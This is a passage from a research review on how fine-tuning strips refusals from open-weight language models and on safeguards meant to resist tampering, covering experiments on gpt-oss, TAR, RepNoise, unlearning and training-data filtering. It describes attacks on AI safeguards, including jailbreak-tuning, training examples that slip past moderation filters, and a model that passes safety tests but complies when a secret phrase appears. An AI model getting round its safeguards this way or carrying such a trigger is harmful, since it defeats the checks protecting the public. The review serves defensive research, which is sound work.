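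*RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes a defence, but first measures what happens without one. It fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen-14B on ten harmful examples each, using standard low-rank adaptation. Gemma then complied with more than 70% of harmful requests on each of three tests, and the smaller Qwen model with 72% to 79%. The larger Qwen model was more capable to begin with, but its refusals collapsed in the same way. All three models are small by current standards. OpenAI's own researchers trained away almost all of the refusals in gpt-oss-120b, a more telling result because the company had given that model extensive safety training with its latest methods.

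Fine-tuning also still weakens safeguards by accident, though this damage may be repairable. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (November 2026) starts from the finding that models refuse fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning for a specialised field. It proposes copying the pattern behind refusals from the original model's weights into the specialised model's, with no further training. This could help a hospital or law firm that wants to restore its model's safeguards, but it gives no protection against someone who removed them on purpose.

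Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make this burdensome. When refusal training is the only safeguard, experiments so far have found it very easy to undo. Thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

### What larger models give away

Counting refusals doesn't account for a model's capability, and a compliant answer from a weak model may be useless. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. Their software removes a model's safeguards and compares the modified version with the original. The "safety gap" is the difference in "effective dangerous capability" between the two.

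The researchers calculated this capability by multiplying the share of dangerous questions the model answers rather than refuses by its accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of related but mostly harmless knowledge. For biology, they measured the first number with 283 questions about biological weapons. They scored the multiple-choice test by checking which option the model assigned the highest probability, instead of having it write an answer, so that refusals would not lower its accuracy.

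In Meta's Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards made no significant difference to accuracy, but it raised the share of dangerous requests the models agreed to, from under 5% for most of the originals to as much as 95% for the modified versions.

Multiplying the two shows why size matters. If a small and a large model both comply with 95% of requests, the small one scores 0.55 × 0.95, or about 0.52, and the large one 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.81. With its safeguards intact and a compliance rate of 5%, the large model would score only about 0.04. Most of the original models scored below 0.05, whatever their size, because the larger ones were also better at refusing. Tests of only the released versions would therefore have shown almost no increase in danger with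 size. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which complied with more requests than the other Llama models even before the researchers changed it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, followed the same general pattern.

The product is a rough measure. It assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones on the same subject, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge may overstate the danger. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random and never refused would still score 0.25. The comparison between model sizes is more informative than any single score, but it covers only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

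The study also qualifies the claim that fine-tuning leaves general ability unharmed. Multiple-choice scores held steady, as they had in Lermen and colleagues' experiments. But when the modified Llama models had to write answers to ordinary trivia questions, another AI model typically rated their answers 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals'. The loss was smaller in larger models, which are the most useful to an attacker. A different way of removing refusals, which edits the weights without training, caused almost no loss.

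Few developers seemed to be making this comparison themselves. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed the public documents of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek in 2025 and found no sign that any of the three had tested its models with the safeguards removed.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss more dangerous

A month later, OpenAI published its own test of this kind in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The company had tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could before deciding whether to release it. Besides removing refusals, the researchers trained the model to become better at biology and hacking.

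The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of more than $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system. They trained one version of the model only to stop refusing requests. They trained another further on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and a third on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker must break into a system and find hidden text.

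The researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether releasing it would add to what attackers already had. They also compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it.

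#### Biology

Scores on many of the biology tests rose substantially during training, partly because the model refused less. On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The rest of the increase came from greater ability, helped by the web browser.

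The gpt-oss model remained weak at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, falling short of the expert baseline even though the researchers had created extra training material for this skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of the unwritten, practical knowledge that biologists pick up at work, and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On four more tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

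Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared better with the three open-weight models. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on one test of laboratory procedures, and clearly ahead of all three on another. That last test used procedures from experts' own work that nobody could find online. The original gpt-oss also beat the three models on it, so the advantage did not depend on the additional training. On the SecureBio tests, the fine-tuned model was about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing the frontier.

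#### Cybersecurity

Training gpt-oss on hacking achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any test. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Three other methods of improving scores added no more than four percentage points.

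The original gpt-oss had never refused any of the hacking tasks, so retraining could not improve its results by removing refusals. The browser also helped little, as the model didn't try it in 74% of cases and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to act on its own, and a little extra training on hacking did not fix these weaknesses.

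Repeated attempts might improve a model's results more than retraining it. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to reach a success rate of 75%. A well-funded group could afford that many when searching published code for flaws, but on a live system they would probably be noticed.

#### How far the result reaches

This test is better evidence about added ability than any count of refusals, and the people who ran it had better tools than most attackers have. It still probably falls short of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was fairly small and their supporting software simple. The data included no examples of previously unknown software flaws. They also did no further pre-training on the model, which might have restored some of the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data.

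The comparison with other open-weight models is biased in the opposite direction. The researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they compared their own model at its most dangerous with the others as released. If they had trained DeepSeek's or Moonshot's model the same way, gpt-oss's small lead in biology might have shrunk or disappeared.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model. SecureBio's part in the testing reduces this concern but does not remove it.

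The finding applies to one model from the summer of 2025. The gains in biology show that fine-tuning can add some ability, though a particular model may have little to gain, as the failure in hacking shows. Neither result shows how a more capable model would respond to the same training. The researchers expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace, and each new release would need its own test. At least one newer developer, Thinking Machines, has accepted this in principle. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says that the company tests its open-weight Inkling models for safety before release and favours releasing models in stages.

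### Closed models can be fine-tuned and tricked too

Defenders of open weights can point out that several of these experiments also worked on closed models. In the 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more harmful answers than Llama 2 after fine-tuning. OpenAI was screening customers' training data at the time, but its system flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. Jailbreaks need no fine-tuning. If a determined attacker can get harmful answers from a closed model, keeping the weights private may seem to achieve little.

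Keeping a model's weights private doesn't make its refusals any stronger, though developers have made some progress against attacks through prompts. Bengio and colleagues collected figures from companies on "prompt injection", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. The attacks' success rate within ten attempts fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high. OpenAI's researchers also assumed that attackers could get past a closed model's safeguards when they used a version of o3 without refusals to stand in for a jailbroken one.

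A provider that hosts a model on its own servers can respond to an attack by monitoring how people use the model, patching the weakness and withdrawing access. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication so that the company could change its service for every customer at once. Meta could not change the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

The same experiment gives an idea of how much a provider's countermeasures can achieve:

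- Existing moderation tools flagged no more than 27% of the harmful training examples, but GPT-4 recognised all 100. A better filter was therefore possible.
- Adding 100 examples of safe behaviour to the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. That was still far above the original 1.8%.
- None of the filters, including GPT-4, flagged another set of ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful. Fine-tuning on those raised the rate to 87.3%.
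- A provider can test each model after fine-tuning, but the researchers produced one that behaved well in such a test and complied when a prompt contained a secret phrase.

A provider's defences for a hosted model can fail, and an attacker who gets a dangerous answer before the provider closes the account can keep it. A provider has the best chance of stopping misuse that takes many requests over a long period, or that many people learn to copy. With an open-weight model, one successful modification works indefinitely, and others can download the result.

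Open-weight models could also make closed models somewhat less safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to discover flaws in similar closed models, where the provider's supervision would make those flaws harder to find. But researchers can also use this access to find and report the flaws.

### From test scores to real harm

All of these results come from laboratories. They leave little doubt that a person with modest resources can make many released models stop refusing harmful requests, but they provide weaker evidence about how useful such a model would be to someone planning an attack.

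These tests are limited partly because a model can agree to every request and still give bad advice. Lermen and colleagues found most refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request", a method that doesn't check whether the other answers were correct. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how harmful an answer was, but nobody tried to carry out the instructions.

Tests of knowledge have their own weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that scores can be too high if a model saw similar questions during training. It urges caution even about striking results, such as a leading model's score of 43.8% on laboratory troubleshooting, compared with 22.1% for experts. Most of OpenAI's biology tests also used harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous ones. Producing a weapon takes materials, equipment and manual skill, and a written test measures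 little of that.

Low scores can be more informative than high ones. Wallace and colleagues argue that a model that does badly in simulated networks lacks skills it would need to carry out cyberattacks on its own, while a model that does well might still fail against a real target. This reasoning holds only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. An attacker with better software could later prove them wrong, and nobody could recall the released weights by then.

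*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) covers the main ways of testing for misuse: automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and human uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without a model's help. It describes uplift trials as the direct measure of what a model adds, and the field of evaluation as a whole as still immature and often opaque. None of the retraining experiments described here included an uplift trial. They also could not measure how many people would want to misuse a modified model, or how many of those people would fail for other reasons.

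## Experiments with safeguards meant to survive retraining

Because a few harmful examples can undo refusal training, researchers have tried since 2023 to build safeguards that still work after someone retrains the weights. They aim to make an attack take more computing power, data or expertise than it is worth, while ordinary users still get a capable model. Casper and colleagues concluded that such safeguards cannot be expected to stop an attacker with unlimited resources.

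### How researchers measure tamper resistance

Researchers usually measure the effort an attack requires in training steps or examples. At each step, the software processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. An attack of 500 steps with 64 examples per batch therefore processes 32,000 examples, though some may be repeats.

They then measure how much of the harmful ability has returned. For dangerous knowledge, most use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the multiple-choice test that Dombrowski and colleagues used to measure the safety gap. Guessing gives a score of 25%. Most of the experiments below use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Without special protection, it scores about 70% on the biology questions. An ideal safeguard would keep that score near 25% no matter how long the attacker trained.

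Researchers also have to measure how much the safeguard reduces the model's general ability. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer could achieve strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise, but the model would then be useless. They also exclude attackers with the resources for a large fraction of the original pre-training, because such attackers could train a model without safeguards from scratch.

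### Self-destructing models and representation noising

In 2023, Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models," which would remain useful for permitted tasks but be hard to adapt to a prohibited one. During training, they simulated someone fine-tuning the model for the prohibited task, then changed its starting weights to make that fine-tuning less successful. This is a form of meta-learning, which is usually used for the opposite purpose of finding starting weights that adapt quickly to new tasks. They tried the method on a small text-classification model, aiming to make it hard to adapt to identifying a person's gender from a short biography while keeping its ability to identify their profession.

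The method trained the model to make the simulated attacker's errors as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this objective on a modern language model, the errors became very large for the first few steps of fine-tuning but then quickly fell. The method needed substantial changes before it could work on language models.

Domenic Rosati and colleagues took another approach in 2024 with representation noising, or RepNoise. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. RepNoise trains the model so that harmful questions and answers produce representations resembling random noise. This is meant to remove the harmful information so that fine-tuning can't recover it.

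*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises the original tests of RepNoise before describing its own. In the original tests, a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with RepNoise still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Rosati's team acknowledged that an attacker could break the defence with a high learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step.

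### How TAR trains against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. It has two stages. The first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering. For dangerous knowledge, this is a form of unlearning that pushes the model's representations of hazardous text towards random values. The second stage trains the model so that the safeguard survives an attack. Its objective is to find weights θ that minimise

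λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned the model.
- D_TR is a set of hazardous text, and L_TR is a loss, or penalty, that is low when the attacked model does badly on that text.
- E is the average over different simulated attacks.
- D_retain is a set of harmless text, and L_retain is low when the model still handles that text well.
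- λ_TR and λ_retain set the importance of each part. For biology, the researchers used 4 and 1.

The algorithm works towards this objective with one loop inside another. The inner loop produces an attacked version of the model by fine-tuning its current weights for 64 steps, as someone trying to restore the dangerous knowledge would.

The outer loop builds the defense. It tests the attacked version on hazardous text and calculates a change to the weights that would make this version do worse. It combines this with a change that preserves performance on harmless text, and applies both to the model as it was before the attack. The cycle then repeats with new simulated attacks. In the experiments on dangerous knowledge, the researchers ran the outer loop 750 times.

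Calculating the defender's change exactly would mean tracing how a small adjustment to the original weights, θ, affects all 64 steps of the attack. TAR approximates this by writing the attacked weights as θ + attack′(θ) and treating attack′(θ), the total shift caused by fine-tuning, as a constant. The algorithm can then find the change that would most reduce the penalty for the attacked version and apply the same change to the original.

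TAR's L_TR is meant to fix the problem with self-destructing models by making the attacked model as uncertain as possible, instead of as wrong as possible. TAR measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when every token is equally likely. In the researchers' training runs, this version eventually held the simulated attacker back through the whole inner loop.

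L_retain has two parts. One is the model's ordinary error in predicting harmless text. The other penalizes changes to the model's representations of that text, measured by their squared distance from the representations it produced at the end of the first stage.

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, varying the data, learning rate, batch size and training method. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. They compared TAR with several other defences, including RMU, a leading unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. The table gives the average results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as percentages.

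| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, no defence and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

After the attacks, RMU gave almost no protection, while TAR kept the scores close to what guessing would produce. TAR also lowered scores on the general knowledge test by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less successful at protecting refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the original, and the model's score on a test of conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

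The researchers also reported that TAR's resistance varied against low-rank adaptation and similar methods, and against some learning rates they had not simulated in training. In an early version of their paper, they claimed that TAR could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but in a later version they wrote "hundreds".

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

In 2025, a group led by Chongyu Fan suggested a simpler way to make a model resist tampering. Unlearning adjusts a model's weights until it fails questions on a dangerous subject. If those weights sit in a "sharp" region, a small change in almost any direction may bring the knowledge back. The group suggested aiming for a "flat" region, where the model still fails after small changes and an attacker has to move the weights further.

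Sharpness-aware unlearning looks for flat regions by minimising

max L_forget(θ + δ) + λ × L_retain(θ), where the maximum covers every shift δ no larger than ρ

L_forget is low when the model fails on the dangerous material. At each step, the algorithm estimates the small shift δ in the weights that would do most to restore the knowledge. It then computes an update that improves the unlearning at the shifted weights and applies it to the original weights. This takes less compute than TAR because a single worst-case shift replaces 64 steps of simulated fine-tuning.

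Fan's group reported that sharpness-aware unlearning, which seeks flatter solutions, resisted relearning better than standard unlearning did. But the method prepares a model only for changes to its weights up to a chosen size, ρ, and an attacker with the weights can keep training past that limit. The main independent retests, which largely overturned the early results for RepNoise and TAR, do not include this method.

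### Knowledge that is hidden but still there

The case for unlearning was that a model cannot reveal knowledge that has been removed from it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that unlearning should ideally survive unfamiliar situations and small amounts of fine-tuning, but that current methods often did not. One possible reason was that they suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

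Fine-tuning a model on the forbidden subject does not easily show whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only hid it. If the model's score rises, the attacker may have uncovered old knowledge or taught the model the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed an experiment that could separate these explanations in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

Researchers collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, split them into five groups, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Retraining could not have taught the model the facts in the fifth group, so any accuracy it regained on them must have come from knowledge still in the weights.

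Deeb and Roger also gave a strict definition of removal. If unlearning had removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, for example, the weights would look no different in a world where it was founded in 1949. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning and Y is the correct answer.

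The experiment tested RMU and two other unlearning methods, one that trained the model to do worse on the forbidden facts and one that trained it on wrong answers. The questions were split into five groups of 157, and the simulated attacker retrained the model on four of them, or 628 questions. The researchers gave the original model the same retraining, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group by the original model's. For knowledge from pre-training, this ratio was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities.

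Retraining recovered much of the forbidden knowledge even when the researchers applied the unlearning method RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%. RepNoise also gave no lasting protection against this retraining attack once they tried enough training settings.

The results were different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. The researchers taught it random birthdays for invented people and then applied unlearning. For two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, which may be little better than guessing on questions with a few options. Studies that teach a model invented facts and then erase them could therefore overstate how durable unlearning is for knowledge from pre-training.

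This test can prove that knowledge is still present but not that it is gone, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some would not expose the rest. Still, the evidence of hidden knowledge is strong for the methods that Deeb and Roger tested. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), by Łucki, Wei and colleagues, similarly found that fine-tuning on unrelated data often restored supposedly unlearned abilities.

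### The source of "fewer than 100 examples"

In November 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse unlearning. The closest match for this figure is an experiment in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The link is an inference from the numbers and from Casper's involvement in both, and the figure may have come from another study, such as the one by Łucki's team.

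Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. They saved each model at eight points during training and added a publicly released TAR model, for 65 models in total. They attacked these models in 11 ways, five of which used only prompts and six of which altered the weights or the model's internal activity. The fine-tuning attacks used no more than 16 steps and 128 examples.

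One attack updated the weights just once, using a batch of 64 examples. This raised the biology score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The table shows the strongest attack of each type on selected methods. Biology scores are percentages, and the conversation score is out of 10.

| Method | Biology before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation before attack |
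|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Prompting barely changed the scores of models protected with representation rerouting or RepNoise, but fine-tuning restored most of what these methods had suppressed. TAR was the only method that largely resisted fine-tuning, but it badly damaged the model, which often struggled to write fluently. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured their biology model's general ability with multiple-choice questions, which don't require a model to write.

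Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score to weigh each method's benefits against its damage. They subtracted the fall in general ability from the fall in the biology score, then divided the result by the largest useful fall in biology, from 70% to the 25% that guessing would give. The TAR model lost 0.42 in biology and 0.38 in general ability, which gives (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or about 0.09. Representation rerouting scored 0.96 out of 1. The score uses results from before any attack, so a method can score well and still be easy to reverse.

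These results support the Update's claim that a small number of examples can undo unlearning, but they don't establish 100 as a general threshold because they come from one fairly small model and one set of biology questions. "Reverse" is also a little strong for some methods, since RMU's score recovered to 57% rather than the original 70%. TAR was an exception, but not a very useful one.

The broader finding has more support than the exact number. Deeb and Roger, neither of whom was in the Update's writing group, showed in their experiment that unlearning usually left the knowledge in place. The evidence against RepNoise comes partly from Rosati, who co-authored Che's paper and whose team invented the method.

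Che and colleagues also argued that testers should tamper with closed models before release, even though customers won't get the weights. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much biology knowledge as the best prompt attack. It also matched or beat the UK AI Security Institute's private prompt attacks on 60 of the models. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an unknown jailbreak might achieve.

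### Why a defence can pass one test and fail the next

Qi and colleagues reran the original tests of RepNoise and TAR to see how much the results depended on small details. They used the models that the RepNoise and TAR teams had released, and mostly kept to the kinds of attack those teams claimed their safeguards could withstand. Xiangyu Qi had also led the 2023 and 2024 experiments on how easily fine-tuning removes refusals, and Henderson, a co-author, had proposed self-destructing models.

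Qi and colleagues began their tests of RepNoise by changing only the order of the training examples. The original software used the same order every time, so repeating the attack always gave the same result. They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as one with no protection.

Qi and colleagues also ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, with 1,000 steps per run. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. Those results were within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, but the most successful run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to that of the original model.

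An average result can be misleading because an attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best model. If an attack succeeded 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The first version of the TAR paper reported the average of 28 attacks on the biology model, and 20 of those were variations on the same method with the same dataset. A defence that stops most of the attacks tested will have a good average even if an attacker can easily find one that works.

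The results also depended on the training software. The teams behind RepNoise and TAR had each written their own training program. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used one from Hugging Face, the attacks succeeded more consistently, and RepNoise offered no more protection than ordinary refusal training.

For TAR, the researchers could also explain why small changes had such a large effect. The first few steps of fine-tuning produced extremely large gradients, the values used to calculate how far to change each weight. The researchers suspected that the resulting updates damaged the model so badly that it could not relearn the biology. Many people who train models already avoid this problem with warm-up, which starts the learning rate near zero and raises it gradually.

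One of the original attacks had used 30 warm-up steps, and its results varied widely. Qi and colleagues used 100 warm-up steps and then gradually lowered the learning rate over the rest of the run. With these changes, the early disruption largely disappeared and the attack consistently restored most of the biology score. Much of TAR's protection therefore seems to have come from making the start of fine-tuning unstable, a weakness similar to the one its designers had found in self-destructing models.

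The way researchers ask questions can also hide a model's knowledge. An early TAR model scored about 25% when the software checked only which answer letter the model gave the highest probability. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in a normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o grade the full answers, and the score rose above 45% without retraining. A second version of TAR fixed this problem but became too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

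Neither method had removed the dangerous material as intended. Fine-tuning a TAR-treated model on text it was meant to retain largely restored the biology knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove. Fine-tuning a RepNoise-treated model on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of its willingness to answer harmful questions.

Rather than dismiss such defences as worthless, Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe them the way certifiers rate safes. One common rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover other tools or longer attacks. A model developer could likewise state which training methods a defence resists, and for how many steps.

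TAR did make attacks require more training. It withstood Che's attacks of 16 steps and 128 examples, while Qi's successful attacks ran for 1,000 steps and processed up to 64,000 examples. But 1,000 steps is cheap on a small model. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps in one data-filtering experiment probably cost about $200. At that rate, 1,000 steps would cost about $20.

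### Retests and new methods in 2026

A larger retest, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), confirmed most of these findings. It applied the same nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. Previous studies had used different attacks and measures of harm, which made their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* also tested 40 training settings for each combination of model and attack, since a determined attacker would do the same.

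The researchers scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the answers complied. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its previous score on a test of general knowledge. Without this condition, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but had lost most of their ability. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test when they tried only to maximise its harmfulness score.

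For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The most effective type was usually "jailbreak-tuning", which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples written in the style of a jailbreak. TAR again gave some protection, reducing the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the unprotected model, but it also reduced the general knowledge score from 45% to about 18%. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

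Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models with 8 billion weights. Four of the defences barely changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks on two of the models. Two others reduced the Llama models' general knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, below what random guessing would give on many multiple-choice tests, and still failed to prevent most of the harm. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

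Some defences did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. After the researchers adjusted its settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The improvement was much smaller on a Llama model, from 0.56 to 0.41. This protection could help a company that runs a fine-tuning service, or a user who accidentally trains on a few harmful examples. However, none of the adjusted defences withstood the full-strength attack.

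The study covers only safeguards that make a model refuse, so it adds little direct evidence about unlearning and none about data filtering. Its main experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, but preliminary tests on larger models gave no sign that size helps. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's harmfulness to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. Casper was again a co-author, so the study is not a fully independent check on his earlier conclusions.

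Researchers are also developing new ways to measure tamper resistance. Most studies test a model only before and after an attack, which gives the same result whether its safeguards failed after ten steps or after 400. *TamperTest* tracks the model throughout fine-tuning and uses the tamper resistance integral to compare different models' resistance. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to retraining is too narrow a goal, because people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal activity much more easily.

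*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) builds on the idea behind TAR by scaling up the attacks that a model faces in training. It remains unclear how any of these methods would perform on the largest open-weight models. Each step of fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model, but an attacker might need fewer steps. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size.

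## Experiments that filter dangerous material out of training data

Safeguards added after pre-training mostly hid dangerous knowledge the model already had. Filtering the training data should leave little for an attacker to uncover. Someone who wants a filtered model to help with a biological weapon has to teach it the biology, which means finding suitable text and paying for the computing time to train on it.

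How much protection filtering gives depends on the computing time and data needed to undo it. Computing time has been cheap in every published experiment so far. The difficulty of obtaining the data varies far more, from specialist collections that take experts months to assemble to viral protein sequences that anyone can download.

### How *Deep Ignorance* removed the material

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. The February 2026 Report relies on this study for its claims about filtering and tampering.

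The researchers used two filters, one after the other. The first checked every training document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which the AI model Llama 3.3 70B had extracted from research papers on subjects relevant to biological weapons. It kept any document that contained fewer than two of the terms. About 92% of the pre-training documents passed.

The second filter was a small language model that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It read the documents that the term list had flagged and estimated how likely each was to contain dangerous material, which reduced false alarms. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the term list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The researchers' published sample of terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", which are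 common in harmless medical writing.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific text and worked questions. The researchers concentrated on two versions of the filter:

- The strong filter deleted everything the term list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second.
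- The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second it kept flagged documents that the small model judged harmless. It removed 4.96% of the documents in that stage.

Even when the researchers ran both filters over all the data, building and running them took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test used in most of the unlearning experiments. They found that a model could do well on these questions without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three existing models scored between 50% and 55% when they were given only the answer choices.

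The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models could answer in this way. They also made a second test, in which the software presented each of the four answers separately and compared the probabilities the model gave them. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The figures below are percentages.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
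|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Both filtered models did little better than chance when the answer options were hidden. On the multiple-choice version, the weak filter removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, though some of the remaining advantage may be test-taking skill.

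The weak filter did not visibly reduce general ability, while the strong one lowered the general knowledge score by 1.7 percentage points. However, the unfiltered model had not learned much biology. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a commercial model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore does not show how well the filter would work on a model that had learned far more from its training data.

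### Ten thousand steps of retraining

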